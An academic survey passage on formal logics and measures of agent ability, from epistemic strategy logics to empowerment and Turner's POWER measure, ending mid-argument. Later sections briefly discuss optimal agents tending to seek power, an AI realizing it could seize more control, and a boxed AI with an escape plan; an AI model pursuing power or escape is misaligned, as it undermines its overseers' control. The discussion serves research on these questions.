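*Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (Werner, 2025) gives the example of a guest who wakes in the dark in an unfamiliar hotel room. Turning on the light reduces the number of ways the room might be but increases the number of strategies the guest can follow. The same is true of the woman at the safe. Without the note, she has two strategies. With it, she has four, because she can assign either press to each reading. Three of these are useless, because two ignore the note and one does the opposite of what it says. The fourth, which follows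 the note, always works.

Groups have a further problem, because each member may know that a plan works without being able to rely on the others to follow it. *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (Belardinelli, Dima and colleagues, 2020) describes a woman and a man trying to meet at 3 p.m. Greenwich time. She doesn't know whether they are in Paris or London, and can go now or wait an hour. He knows which city they are in, but if it is London, he doesn't know whether the clocks are on summer time. He can go at three or at four, local time. In fact they are in Paris in winter, where it is already four. Suppose their plan is that she goes now, while he goes at four if they are in Paris and at three if they are in London.

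This plan works in every situation that either of them considers possible, so on the usual definition they have the subjective ability to meet. But she is counting on him to go at three if they are in London, where he couldn't rule out that it was summer time and three o'clock had already passed. He would have no good reason to go, so she has no good reason to expect him to. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore also study a stricter notion that requires the plan's success to be *common knowledge*, meaning that both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on. By that standard, they can't arrange the meeting.

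### Why the standard model has no overconfident agents

Subjective ability implies objective ability. If an agent has subjective ability in its real situation $s$, then some uniform strategy succeeds from every situation $s'$ with $s' \sim s$, where $\sim$ means "looks the same to the agent". Since $\sim$ is an equivalence relation, $s \sim s$, so the strategy also succeeds from $s$. The reverse doesn't hold, as the two-code safe shows.

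If subjective ability stands for first-person power, the standard model can represent an agent who underrates herself but not one who overrates herself. It can't represent the woman with the false memory, because it requires the real situation to be among those an agent considers possible. She is certain that the code is 417, so she has ruled out the real situation.

The model lets an agent underrate her own power, but only mildly. The woman at the two-code safe has no press she can rely on, but she doesn't think that the safe is beyond her. She would be less confident if she also thought that the bolt might have rusted solid, because then she wouldn't even know that a winning press exists. But she could never be sure that the safe won't open if it really would, because she always counts the real situation among the possibilities. Since the model allows for doubt but not for false conviction,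 the retired clerk who is convinced that she has forgotten the code doesn't fit it any better than the woman with the false memory does.

This restriction is hard to remove without changing the definition of subjective ability, because that definition already includes knowledge. Belardinelli and colleagues show that "agent $i$ knows that $\varphi$" is equivalent to the subjective reading of $\langle\langle i \rangle\rangle\, \varphi\, \mathsf{U}\, \varphi$, where $\mathsf{U}$ means "until". "$\varphi$ until $\varphi$" is true whenever $\varphi$ is true now, whatever strategy the agent follows, so the formula only requires that $\varphi$ be true in every situation the agent considers possible. To represent overconfidence, a logician has to change what the agent can consider possible.

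### Beliefs that can be false

The obvious change is to replace knowledge with belief. In each situation, the agent then believes a set of situations to be possible, and this set may leave out the real one. Logicians usually still require the set to contain at least one situation, so that her beliefs are consistent, and assume that she is right about what she believes. The derivation above no longer works, because a strategy can succeed in every situation she believes possible and still fail in the real one.

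The table shows what can happen at the two-code safe. "Subjective ability" now means that the same press would work in every situation she believes possible.

| Real situation | What she believes possible | Objective ability | Subjective ability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code is 7 | 7 or 8 | Yes | No | She guesses |
| Code is 7 | 7 only | Yes | Yes | She presses 7 and it opens |
| Code is 7 | 8 only | Yes | Yes | She presses 8 and fails |
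| Bolt has rusted solid | 8 only | No | Yes | She presses 8 and fails |
| Code is 7 | Rusted bolt only | Yes | No | She doesn't try |

If her beliefs amount to knowledge, only the top two rows are possible. When the bolt has rusted, she believes she can open the safe, but she can't in any sense. When the code is 7 and she is sure it is 8, she believes she can open the safe and objectively she can, but the press she has chosen won't open it. Comparing the two "ability" columns would not reveal this error. To detect it, someone has to work out what the strategy she believes in would do in the real situation. The result is her effective capacity.

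*A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (2022) makes this kind of comparison for automated systems. It sets strategies that respond to true observations beside strategies that respond to the system's beliefs, and asks what each achieves against the same behavior by the environment. In one example, a system trusts its sensors and so believes that another agent is slow when it is actually fast. ("Doxastic" means "concerning belief".)

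An agent can have the power to succeed and still fail by using the wrong strategy, as a missile defense failure in 1991 shows. Jiang and Naumov (2023) use it as their main example in *The Logic of Doxastic Strategies*. On February 15, during the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush credited the American Patriot system with intercepting 41 of the 42 Iraqi Scud missiles it had engaged. Ten days later, a radar detected a Scud approaching Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The radar measured its position and velocity correctly, and the Patriot was capable of intercepting it. But the Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and converting the count to seconds introduced an error of about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had grown to about 0.34 seconds, long enough for a Scud to travel more than 500 meters. As a result, the launcher pointed the wrong way,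 and the Scud hit a barracks, killing 28 American soldiers and wounding nearly 100.

Jiang and Naumov represent such beliefs by separating the data an agent has from the data it trusts. They define the data as supporting a strategy if a single action would succeed in every situation that fits the data and in which the trusted data are accurate. At Dhahran the clock was wrong, so this definition excludes the real situation. In the situation that remains, the clock is right and the computed direction destroys the Scud. If the agent trusts no data, no situation is excluded on these grounds, and belief becomes knowledge again. In this logic, false confidence always comes from trusting bad data, so an investigator can ask which trusted data were wrong.

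The Scud's position and velocity were enough to establish that some launch direction would destroy it. To work out which direction, the Patriot system also needed the time since the measurement, but its clock gave the wrong value.

The definition gives odd results when trusted sources contradict each other. Suppose two notes sit beside the keypad, one giving 7 and the other 8, and the woman trusts both. No situation makes both notes accurate, so there are none left to consider, and any claim is trivially true of all of them. She then counts as believing both that every press will open the safe and that none will. The usual requirement that beliefs be consistent rules this out, but it doesn't settle which note she should stop trusting.

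### A winning strategy that Boris can't find

Chess has no hidden information, so players can tell every position from every other. If a player has a winning strategy, then under ATL that player has both the objective and the subjective ability to win. This describes most chess players poorly, because they can see the whole board but can't calculate far enough ahead to find the strategy.

Werner distinguishes all the strategies that are logically open to an agent from those the agent can actually generate, given its know-how and limited capacities. Boris, an average player, may have a strategy that would beat Bobby but be unable to generate it. Bobby, a grandmaster, knows that strategy, so he has a better idea of Boris's best-case capacity than Boris does. Anyone defining a numerical measure of power must also decide whether to count plans that an agent would never find.

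Boris already has all the information about the board. He needs what Werner calls strategic information, meaning information about what to do. Bobby could give him this by telling him the moves, and Boris could gradually acquire some of it through training. By contrast, the woman at the safe already knows how to press buttons and only needs a fact about the lock.

Werner calls the larger set of strategies objective, and also uses "objective" for any judgment made from outside the agent, whether by an all-knowing observer or by another agent with different information. The word therefore covers both the truth about an agent and what others believe about it. Werner's formal definition doesn't mention an observer. Under that definition, an agent objectively can achieve something if one of its logically possible strategies achieves it in every outcome that the strategy allows. This is a fact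 about the agent, whereas another agent's judgment is third-person power. The two agree in the chess example because Bobby happens to be right.

Werner's "subjective ability" is closer to effective capacity than to first-person power. Werner writes that an agent with subjective ability must realize that she is able to act, but the formula requires only that a strategy she can generate would succeed. The retired clerk is unaware of her ability, yet she arguably satisfies the formula, at least when her fingers would get the code right. Werner acknowledges the gap and suggests separating what an agent can really do from what it knows it can do.

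Werner's test of an agent's expectations is more useful for first-person power. The expectations are correct if they include everything that could really result from a strategy. The test therefore detects when an agent overrates a strategy, but not when the agent underrates it. If Boris is sure that his attack will win and Bobby has a defense, Boris's expectations are incorrect. But if Boris thinks that his attack might fail when it is actually unstoppable, his expectations still count as correct, because he hasn't ruled out anything that could happen.

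In ATL, a strategy also has to work whatever other people do. In Werner's example, Henry can meet Sue because he knows she will be at a chess match at ten the next morning. In ATL he lacks this ability, because Sue could stay at home, and would if she knew his plans. Werner adds a weaker sense of "can" that takes the agent's information about other people's intentions as given. Much of people's everyday power is surely of this weaker sort, and they can lose it without noticing when someone else changes their mind.

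Most of these definitions also don't allow for degrees of ability. A woman guessing between two codes and a woman guessing among 1,000 both lack subjective ability, although the first will succeed half the time. Werner's probabilistic version, in which an agent can achieve something *with probability p*, would distinguish them.

### Does power require knowledge?

Another group of logicians starts from the idea of an agent "seeing to it that" something is so, abbreviated *stit*. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) explains that they distinguish *causal* ability, which ignores what the agent knows, from *epistemic* ability, which takes it into account. The woman at the two-code safe has the causal ability to open it but not the epistemic ability.

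The epistemic sense has proved difficult to formalize. Combining "she knows that" with "she is able to" gives the wrong result, because the woman knows that some press she is able to make will open the safe, even though she doesn't know which one. *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic* (2023) reports that critics have made similar complaints about many earlier logics of know-how. Some logicians have responded by treating "knowing how" as a basic notion rather than defining it in terms of "knowing that".

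Horty and Pacuit instead add *action types* to the logic. Pressing 7 when the code is 7 and pressing 7 when the code is 8 are particular acts of the same type with opposite results. The woman can choose the type, but not which particular act she performs. On their proposal, she has the epistemic ability to open the safe if there is an available type of action that she knows will open it. For a single action, an agent has epistemic ability exactly when she has subjective ability.

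Jan Broersen's analysis doesn't need types. He holds that she has the ability if it is possible that she *knows that she is seeing to it* that the safe opens. This formula gives the right answers if her knowledge covers what she is doing as well as the situation before she acts. If it covers only that earlier situation, she doesn't know which button she is pressing even while she presses it, and by the formula she lacks the ability even after she has read the note. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) takes a related approach, including each agent's strategy in the state itself so that the logic can express what an agent knows once it takes its own strategy into account.

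Lorini, Troquard and colleagues go further in *Grounding Power on Actions and Mental Attitudes* by making awareness part of the meaning of "power". In their view, a thief has the power to open a safe only if he knows the combination. They also consider someone facing two doors, one of which hides a treasure. He correctly believes that he can get the treasure, since he can open either door. But there is no particular door that he correctly believes would give him the treasure, so he doesn't have the power to get it.

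"Correctly believes" here means only that he believes it and it is true. This makes power rather easy to acquire by luck. If he became convinced for no reason that the treasure was behind door A, and it was, he would have the power to get it. The woman at the safe would have the same kind of power if she misremembered her old locker code as the code to the safe and the two happened to match.

In this logic, an agent has the power to achieve something if and only if it correctly believes that it has that power. Agents can therefore believe in powers they lack, but they can't have a power without believing in it. This reverses the standard model, in which agents can be unaware of abilities they have but can't believe in ones they lack. Lorini and colleagues can still describe the retired clerk with a separate formula for objective capability, which doesn't require awareness, but they don't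 call what she has a power. The logic also covers only single actions, so the woman who plans to read the note and then press a button doesn't yet have the power to open the safe.

Lorini and colleagues apply the same requirement to influence. One agent can influence another only if it has an available action that it would correctly believe to produce the intention it wants. The prophet whose admirers serve her before she notices has no such power over them. But Lorini and colleagues also recognize power based on dependence, which an agent has over anyone whose goal nobody else can achieve without its help. This kind of power doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. A night porter who holds the only key to a laboratory has it over a researcher who wants to get in, even if the porter thinks there are a dozen copies.

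## How much control does an agent have in bits, by its own model and by the true one?

Logics of ability mostly deal with whether an agent can bring about one particular result. Designers of artificial agents often want a number for how much an agent can affect, without picking a result first. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed such a measure in *Empowerment*. An agent's *empowerment* is how much, in bits, its actions can determine what it observes next. The calculation starts from a list of what each action does, which can come from the agent's beliefs or from the facts, so the same agent can have two figures. The difference between them is a much less reliable measure of how wrong the agent is about its own power than it seems.

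### Actions as messages

The measure comes from information theory. The agent's action counts as the message sent, and its next observation as the message received. The *mutual information* between the two is the average amount someone learns about the action by seeing the observation.

Suppose a stagehand tosses a coin to decide which of two buttons to press. If one button lights a red lamp and the other a green one, anyone who sees the lamp knows which button he pressed. The mutual information between button and lamp is then 1 bit, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If both buttons light the red lamp, seeing it doesn't help identify the button, and the mutual information is 0. If each button lights its own lamp nine times in ten and the other lamp the rest of the time, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

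The amount also depends on how often he presses each button. If he always presses the same one, the lamp reveals nothing new, although he could have pressed the other. Empowerment therefore takes the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions would give:

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A;O) = \max_{p(a)} \sum_{a,o} p(a)\,p(o\mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(o\mid a)}{p(o)}$$

$p(a)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$, $p(o\mid a)$ is the probability that this action leads to observation $o$, and $p(o)$ is the overall probability of $o$. If each action can lead to only one observation, the formula reduces to $\log_2$ of the number of different observations the agent can produce. Two buttons with different effects give 1 bit, four give 2 and eight give 3. Two buttons with the same effect count as one.

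Mutual information alone can't distinguish control from correlation. A man who takes his umbrella when he sees dark clouds doesn't control the rain, though his umbrella and the rain carry information about each other. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) avoids this problem by supposing that a random source, unconnected to anything else, picks the actions. If the man took his umbrella at random, his choice would no longer be correlated with the weather. The people in Jenkins and Ward's experiments judged their control by their number of successes, and would have needed a test like this one to judge it accurately.

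The result also depends on which observations count as different. Turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same effect on the book but feels different to the reader. The 2005 paper counts only differences that the agent itself can perceive. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives any result, this adds nothing to her empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can observe it. Even a calculation from the true effects therefore leaves out some of what people normally call power. For example, a woman's decision in her will about who gets her house adds no bits to her empowerment, because she won't be alive to perceive the result.

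### Objective, subjective and true empowerment

Wilson and colleagues call the figure *objective empowerment* if $p(o\mid a)$ describes the true effects of the agent's actions, and *subjective empowerment* if it describes the effects the agent expects. Subjective empowerment measures first-person power in bits. Objective empowerment is closer to best-case capacity, because it assumes the agent chooses actions in the most informative way, whether or not it would.

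They call the control an agent can actually exercise *true empowerment*, but they couldn't find a workable way to define it. They use an example from Polani to show how preferences complicate it. A football player with the ball has a lot of control over where it goes next, but in front of an open goal, his wish to score leaves him only one option, so his "actual" empowerment is smaller. On this view, an agent that always takes the best option has no actual empowerment. That is an odd way to describe someone who keeps getting what he wants, and the player could still kick the ball wide if he wanted to.

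Klyubin and colleagues had already used the words "objective" and "subjective" in 2008 for a slightly different contrast. Their objective version uses full information about the state of the world, while their subjective version uses only what the agent's sensors have recorded. The two differ because the agent lacks information, not because it holds false beliefs.

When an agent chooses what to do, it can use only its own estimate of its control. For this reason, *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) writes empowerment in terms of the agent's own predictions. A robot that seeks empowerment therefore seeks what it believes to be empowerment. Suppose it can have either a panel of three buttons that have three different effects, as it expects, or a panel of four buttons that it wrongly believes have four different effects. It will choose the four buttons, because it expects 2 bits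 from them and only $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits from the three. If the four buttons really have only two effects, it ends up with 1 bit.

### Buttons and switches

Suppose the stagehand works several panels, and each press lights one colored lamp for a moment. On the first panel, he believes the four buttons light red, blue, green and yellow lamps. In fact, the first two light the red lamp and the other two light the green one. He thinks he has 2 bits of control, but he has 1.

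On the second panel he underestimates his control. He believes that the first two buttons both light red and the other two both light green, but the four buttons really light four different lamps. He has 1 bit by his own model and 2 by the true one. The extra control doesn't help him when he wants red, because he thinks either of the first two buttons will light it. If he picks between them at random, he expects red every time but gets blue half the time.

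The third panel has two switches, one for red and one for green, and he mistakes each for the other. His control is 1 bit by both his own model and the true one, because he is right that the switches have different effects. But whenever he tries to get one color, he gets the other.

On the fourth panel, he knows that one switch lights the red lamp and the other lights the green, but he thinks both arrangements are equally likely. In his model, each switch has an even chance of lighting each lamp. If he forgot which switch he had pressed, seeing the red lamp would not help him work it out, so his subjective empowerment is 0 bits. His objective empowerment is 1 bit.

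| Panel | Bits by his model | True bits | What happens when he wants a particular lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four buttons, two real effects | 2 | 1 | He can get red or green, but never blue or yellow |
| Four buttons, four real effects | 1 | 2 | He gets red or green half the time, and never tries for the others |
| Two switches, the wrong way round | 1 | 1 | He always gets the wrong lamp |
| Two switches, unsure which is which | 0 | 1 | He gets the right lamp half the time |
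| Two switches, right about both | 1 | 1 | He always gets the right lamp |

The two figures agree both when he always fails and when he always succeeds. He also does better when he thinks he has no control than when he is confident but has the switches the wrong way round. The formula measures how well the lamp identifies the switch. It doesn't depend on which lamp he wanted, so swapping the lamps doesn't change the result.

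With the switches the wrong way round, he is in the same position as Master, whose household god reversed everything he tried to do. Once he learns that they are reversed, he can get the result he wants every time, and he would probably learn it from a single press. The mistake matters most when he gets only one attempt or can't see the result until much later.

### Being unsure and being wrong

The unsure stagehand scores 0 because the calculation averages each switch's effects over the two possible arrangements before working out the empowerment. That seems harsh, since he knows that one of his switches lights the red lamp. Working out the empowerment for each arrangement first and then averaging would give 1 bit, because he has 1 bit either way. Much the same difference arose at the two-code safe, where the woman knew that some press would win but not which.

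*Empowerment*, the 2013 introduction to the measure, gives a general rule for such cases:

$$E_{\text{free}} \le E(K) \le E(R)$$

$E_{\text{free}}$ is the empowerment of an agent that knows only how likely each state of the world is. $E(K)$ is the average empowerment of an agent that can recognize some features of its situation, and $E(R)$ is the average for an agent that always knows the exact state. So if an agent has the right probabilities, missing information never raises its subjective empowerment above the true average.

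In a single case, however, an agent with accurate probabilities can overrate itself. Suppose the stagehand knows there is an even chance that his panel of four buttons has no electricity. Half the time each button would light a different lamp, and half the time none would do anything, so by his own model he has 1 bit of control. The true figure is 0 bits if the electricity is off and 2 if it is on, so he is wrong by 1 bit either way, though he has made no mistake. A researcher who compared the two figures on one occasion couldn't tell whether the stagehand had a bad model of the panel or a reasonable doubt about the electricity.

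A second press can also change how much control the unsure stagehand has over the final lamp. If he has to choose both presses in advance, and only the final lamp counts, he still has 0 bits. If he can look at the first lamp before choosing again, he learns which switch is which and can light whichever lamp he likes, so he has 1 bit. Researchers call the first calculation open-loop and the second closed-loop. According to the 2013 introduction, most published work had used open-loop calculations because the mathematics is simpler. These calculations can underestimate the control of agents that learn as they act.

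### Cheese, shocks and a cue

Wilson and colleagues calculated subjective empowerment for an artificial agent in a small T-shaped maze. One arm holds cheese and the other gives a shock, with an even chance of either arrangement. The agent can go left, go right or go down to a cue that shows which arm holds the cheese. It can't leave an arm after entering it, so from then on it observes the same cheese or shock whatever it does.

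At the start, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. Going left and going right each offer an even chance of cheese or a shock, so the formula counts them as a single action, and the only other action is going to the cue. In a trap the agent has 0 bits, because nothing it does makes any difference. After it visits the cue, its three actions lead to three different observations, so its empowerment rises by only 0.585 bits, to $\log_2 3$ or about 1.585 bits, even though the cue provides 1 bit of information about where the cheese is.

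These results support the paper's main hypothesis, that exploring can increase an agent's empowerment. The researchers set the agent's beliefs about the maze to the true probabilities, so its subjective and objective empowerment were the same throughout. The results therefore don't show what happens when an agent misjudges its own control.

Wilson and colleagues' formula gives a score from an onlooker's point of view, though they don't calculate it. An onlooker who already knows where the cheese is would say that the agent's three actions lead to three different observations from the start, and so would credit the agent with 1.585 bits of control.

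| Moment | By the agent's model | By the bystander's model |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1.585 |
| In a trap | 0 | 0 |
| After the cue | 1.585 | 1.585 |

In the bystander's view, visiting the cue gives the agent no new control. Neither the agent nor the bystander is mistaken about the maze. Like the employee who knew the code to the safe, the bystander holds fixed a fact that is uncertain under the probabilities Wilson and colleagues call true. Here, that fact is the position of the cheese.

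An agent with false beliefs could get the bystander's score too. Suppose it were certain that the cheese was on the left when it was on the right. It would expect three different observations from its three actions, so it would credit itself with 1.585 bits, but it would then go left and get a shock.

The scores also depend on how much the agent can see. In the standard version of this maze in the pymdp software package, the agent also observes its own position, which makes 24 possible observations. It can then distinguish the left arm from the right one even if it doesn't know which holds the cheese, so its empowerment is already at its maximum before it visits the cue. Wilson and colleagues built their smaller maze partly for this reason. They suggest counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about, which here would be cheese, a shock or neither. That would return its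 starting empowerment to 1 bit, but it would also make the measure depend on what the agent wants, which empowerment was meant to avoid.

### What a difference in bits reveals

If the subjective and objective figures differ, the agent's model of its actions must differ from the model used to calculate the objective figure. But the agent may be wrong about every action it has even when the figures are equal. *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) gives an example. Shuffling the letters on a keyboard preserves the information that passes from the keys to the screen, since each key still types one character, but a typist who hasn't noticed the change will produce nonsense.

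Reddy and colleagues wanted to score interfaces, such as those for artificial limbs, without knowing what the user was trying to do, so they added a second term that rewards an interface when people's commands vary between situations but stay consistent within each. They assumed that a confusing interface makes commands more erratic. In 540,000 examples of people using keyboards and eye-gaze interfaces, the combined score had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with how well people did their tasks. The score is useful evidence when nobody can ask the user anything, but it depends on confusion showing up in behavior. It could miss the mistake of someone like the stagehand, who is sure about his switches and would press the wrong ones without hesitating.

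*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a general version of the point. It considers how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. In one example, a person has one of two goals, and an interface delivers the right outcome nine times in ten and otherwise fails in the same way for both goals. The observer learns 0.9 bits on average. If the interface instead swaps the two goals' outcomes, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, but the person's success rate falls from 90% to zero. So no amount of this kind of information can guarantee any success.

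Bits can also come from control over things nobody cares about. In another example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person may have any one of four goals, and a robot decides which parts of the environment respond to her. If it lets her flip seven irrelevant switches over three steps, she has 9 bits of empowerment but can't reach any of the goals. If it freezes the switches and lets her pursue her goal instead, she can reach any of the four, but her empowerment is only about 3.7 bits, so a robot that tried to maximize her empowerment would give her the switches.

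It is safer to infer bits from success. Someone who can reliably bring about any of four mutually exclusive outcomes she chooses must have at least 2 bits of objective empowerment, because her choice can be identified from the outcome. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues extend this to imperfect success. By their formula, a person who can reach whichever she chooses of two mutually exclusive goals 90% of the time must have at least 0.53 bits. A low objective figure therefore limits what an agent can reliably do, provided that the calculation counts all the outcomes that matter. The stagehand with the first panel expects to be able to light any of four lamps, but he has only 1 bit, so his plans for at least some of them must sometimes fail, though the figure isn't enough to tell which.

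Mismatch capacity, a concept from information theory, comes closer to true empowerment. It is the highest rate at which messages still get through reliably when the receiver interprets signals by a fixed rule that may be wrong. *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Mismatched Decoding* (Scarlett, Guillén i Fàbregas and colleagues, 2020) surveys the subject. If the receiver takes every red signal for green and every green signal for red, the mismatch capacity is 0, although the ordinary capacity is 1 bit per signal. So unlike empowerment, mismatch capacity distinguishes the stagehand who mixes up his switches from the one who doesn't. But its definition allows someone who knows the true channel to design the code, whereas the stagehand chooses his actions using the same false model he uses to predict their results.

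A more direct check is to compare the two models one action at a time. On the third panel, this would show that the stagehand expects red from the switch that lights green. It would also show the errors on the other panels, but not how much each error hinders him. A stagehand who never wants a blue or yellow lamp isn't hindered by being wrong about them, so a researcher also has to consider his goals.

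## Should a measure of power count plans the agent would never find?

Boris, an average chess player, may have a winning strategy that he will never find. Whether a measure of power counts such strategies matters for Boris but not for an ideal player, who would find them all. One influential measure of power was first used to study ideal agents, and it gives strange results for agents who aren't ideal.

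### The best that anyone could do

The AI researcher Alexander Turner and several coauthors developed this measure in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) to study whether AI agents with very different goals would all tend to seek power. They needed a measure that didn't depend on any one goal, so they averaged over many and called the result POWER.

In their models, an agent moves between a finite number of states. It picks an action in each state, and the action sets the probabilities of the next one. A goal is a reward function $R$, which assigns a number to every state. The agent collects the number for each state it visits, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total that an agent with goal $R$ could expect to collect from state $s$ if it always chose perfectly. The measure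 is

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over goals that come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the starting state, over which the agent has no control. The fraction in front turns the total into a kind of average per step, because the total itself tends to grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

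Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its present state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If it can also move to a second state and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. A patient agent that can settle in any of $n$ states has a POWER of $n/(n+1)$.

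Because $V^*$ is the value of acting optimally, POWER measures best-case capacity. This works for ideal agents, whose best-case and effective capacities are the same, but less well for people. As Turner and colleagues point out, the reader picks a winning lottery ticket under some policy, yet it would be odd to say the reader has a reliable power to win.

### A dozen soldiers

Turner gave a more dramatic example in a short talk in June 2020, posted online under the username TurnTrout. A dozen soldiers are about to shoot someone. Human brains aren't secure systems, so there is probably some bizarre series of twitches that would incapacitate every soldier who saw it. A perfect chooser in the victim's position would make those twitches and then pursue its goal, whatever that was.

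Suppose a free and patient person could settle in any of 99 states, one of which is death. Her POWER is 0.99. The person facing the soldiers also has a POWER of 0.99, because the twitches would let her reach the same 99 states. If no such twitches exist, she can only die, and her POWER is 1/2. So her score depends almost entirely on a fact about the soldiers' brains that neither she nor anyone else knows.

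When a commenter questioned the twitches, the reply cited epilepsy. Flashing lights do set off seizures in some people, but disabling twelve soldiers at once by twitching is a much stronger claim. The argument doesn't depend on the twitches being real, though, because the lottery ticket example illustrates the same point without any strange biology.

### Replacing the ideal agent with the real one

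Turner's repaired measure depends on how well the prisoner herself would do, given how she makes decisions, whereas the original depends on how well a perfect chooser would do in her position. The repaired measure treats her as an algorithm that takes in a goal and everything she has observed so far, and outputs a strategy. It then averages the results over many goals. Whatever her goal, the prisoner would probably plead or run, and the soldiers would shoot her.

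Turner and colleagues make this precise in an appendix. They introduce a function, *pol*, that returns a policy for each goal, roughly "the best policy which the agent knows about". The repaired measure replaces the value of perfect choices with the value of that policy:

$$\mathrm{POWER}^{pol}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^{pol(R,\gamma)}_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

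They illustrate it with a fork. Half of the available actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one dead end and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third dead end, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. There are $10^{10^{10}}$ actions, so an agent that learns by trying them at random will almost certainly never find the third or fourth dead end. The scores below assume that rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1 and that the agent is perfectly patient.

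| What the agent knows | At the fork | After going left | After going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

An agent that knows everything has more power on the right, where it can choose among three dead ends, but an agent that doesn't know the rare actions has more power on the left, because on the right it will end up in the fifth dead end whatever it wants. An adviser who considered only best-case capacity would send this second agent right, where it has less power.

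The policy that *pol* returns may rest on false beliefs, but its value depends on what would really happen, so the repaired measure describes effective capacity. It can detect an error that empowerment misses, such as the stagehand mixing up his two switches. Suppose he presses one switch, once, and the two lamps have random rewards. He tries for the better lamp and gets the worse one, so he scores 1/3, the average of the smaller of two random numbers. He would score 1/2 if he chose at random and 2/3 if he had the switches the right way round. His first-person power on the same scale is 2/3, because that is the average he expects.

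Turner also thinks the repair explains how people can have power even if each of them is only ever going to do one thing. The prisoner's brain and her actual goal may determine what she does next, but we can still work out how well the same decision-making would have served other goals. This resembles the conditional analysis of ability, with "if she tried" replaced by "if that were her goal".

### What counts as findable, and which goals count

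People in the audience saw problems with the repair. Daniel Filan said that many systems don't take a goal as an input. A program that has learned to play an Atari game may have a goal somewhere in its neural network, but nobody can simply swap that goal for another. Turner agreed that this would be a serious worry for anyone who wanted to compute the measure. He defended the measure as a conceptual tool for understanding what people have in mind when they think about power, even if nobody divides neatly into a goal and an algorithm.

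Filan's objection has less force against what Tarsney calls language agents, which take an objective from a user in ordinary language and plan how to achieve it. A researcher could give such an agent a hundred objectives and record how well it does. That would show how well it pursues goals people give it, but it may pursue a goal of its own better or worse.

Ben Pace was unsure which plans count as findable for a human, and even less sure for an AI system, which might at some point realize that it could take far more control than before. Turner suggested limiting how much experience the algorithm has had, or stopping its search after a fixed time, but admitted that he had no clean answer. Any such limit will be somewhat arbitrary. A woman who needs 40 minutes to work out how to open a puzzle box can open it given an hour but not given ten minutes. A description of her power is incomplete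 without the time limit, though most everyday statements about ability leave it out too.

A questioner, habryka, objected that an average over goals needs weights, and that strange enough weights give absurd results. If most of the goals considered are to be unable to do anything, then shutting down looks like the way to achieve most of them. Turner replied that in a finite model it's reasonable to treat all states alike, and that doing so recovers the normal notion of power. He was less sure what to do with infinitely many possible goals.

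Even if a measure treats all states alike, its scores depend heavily on how the states are listed. Being dead scores 1/2, because death gets a random reward like every other state. A prisoner who can't leave her cell but can keep its walls any of nine colors scores 0.9 if the list has a separate state for each color.

Turner and colleagues accept that POWER depends on the choice of goals, and their theorems account for this. For any distribution of goals, they consider every way of shuffling which states get which rewards. If one state has a copy of all the options in another, perhaps with some extra ones, it has at least as much POWER under at least half of the shuffled versions. This supports comparing a state with more options to one with fewer of the same kind, but not comparing options of different kinds.

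The proof of Tarsney's theorem that no complete ranking exists contains an example of powers that differ in kind. Suppose a hospital is appointing one of four surgeons. A board member can either veto one candidate, after which a lottery picks from the other three, or sponsor one, which raises that candidate's chance to 1/2 and leaves the others with 1/6 each. If she dislikes only one candidate, the veto guarantees an acceptable surgeon, while sponsoring gives her one with probability 5/6. If she likes only one, the veto gets her that surgeon with probability 1/3 and sponsoring with probability 1/2. The veto is therefore the greater power if she is easy to please, and sponsoring is greater if she is hard to please. Two colleagues could agree on every fact about her position and still disagree about how powerful she is, because they have different goals in mind.

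### The prisoner with an escape plan

Rob Miles observed that an AI system in a box seems to gain power when it gets out, but if it already has a good plan for getting out, it seems to have that power before it leaves. Turner called this the big issue with defining power by the best attainable value. He said that an agent with consistent beliefs won't expect to gain power, because it has already counted whatever it expects to happen. It sees itself gain or lose power only when something surprises it.

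The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a prisoner could achieve nothing inside and everything outside, so that the value attainable from her position is 0 if she stays in and 1 if she gets out. She thinks her plan has a 0.8 chance of working. Her estimate of the value she can attain is already 0.8. Tomorrow it will be 1 if the plan works and 0 if it fails, and the average of those, by her own probabilities, is

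$$0.8\times 1+0.2\times 0=0.8$$

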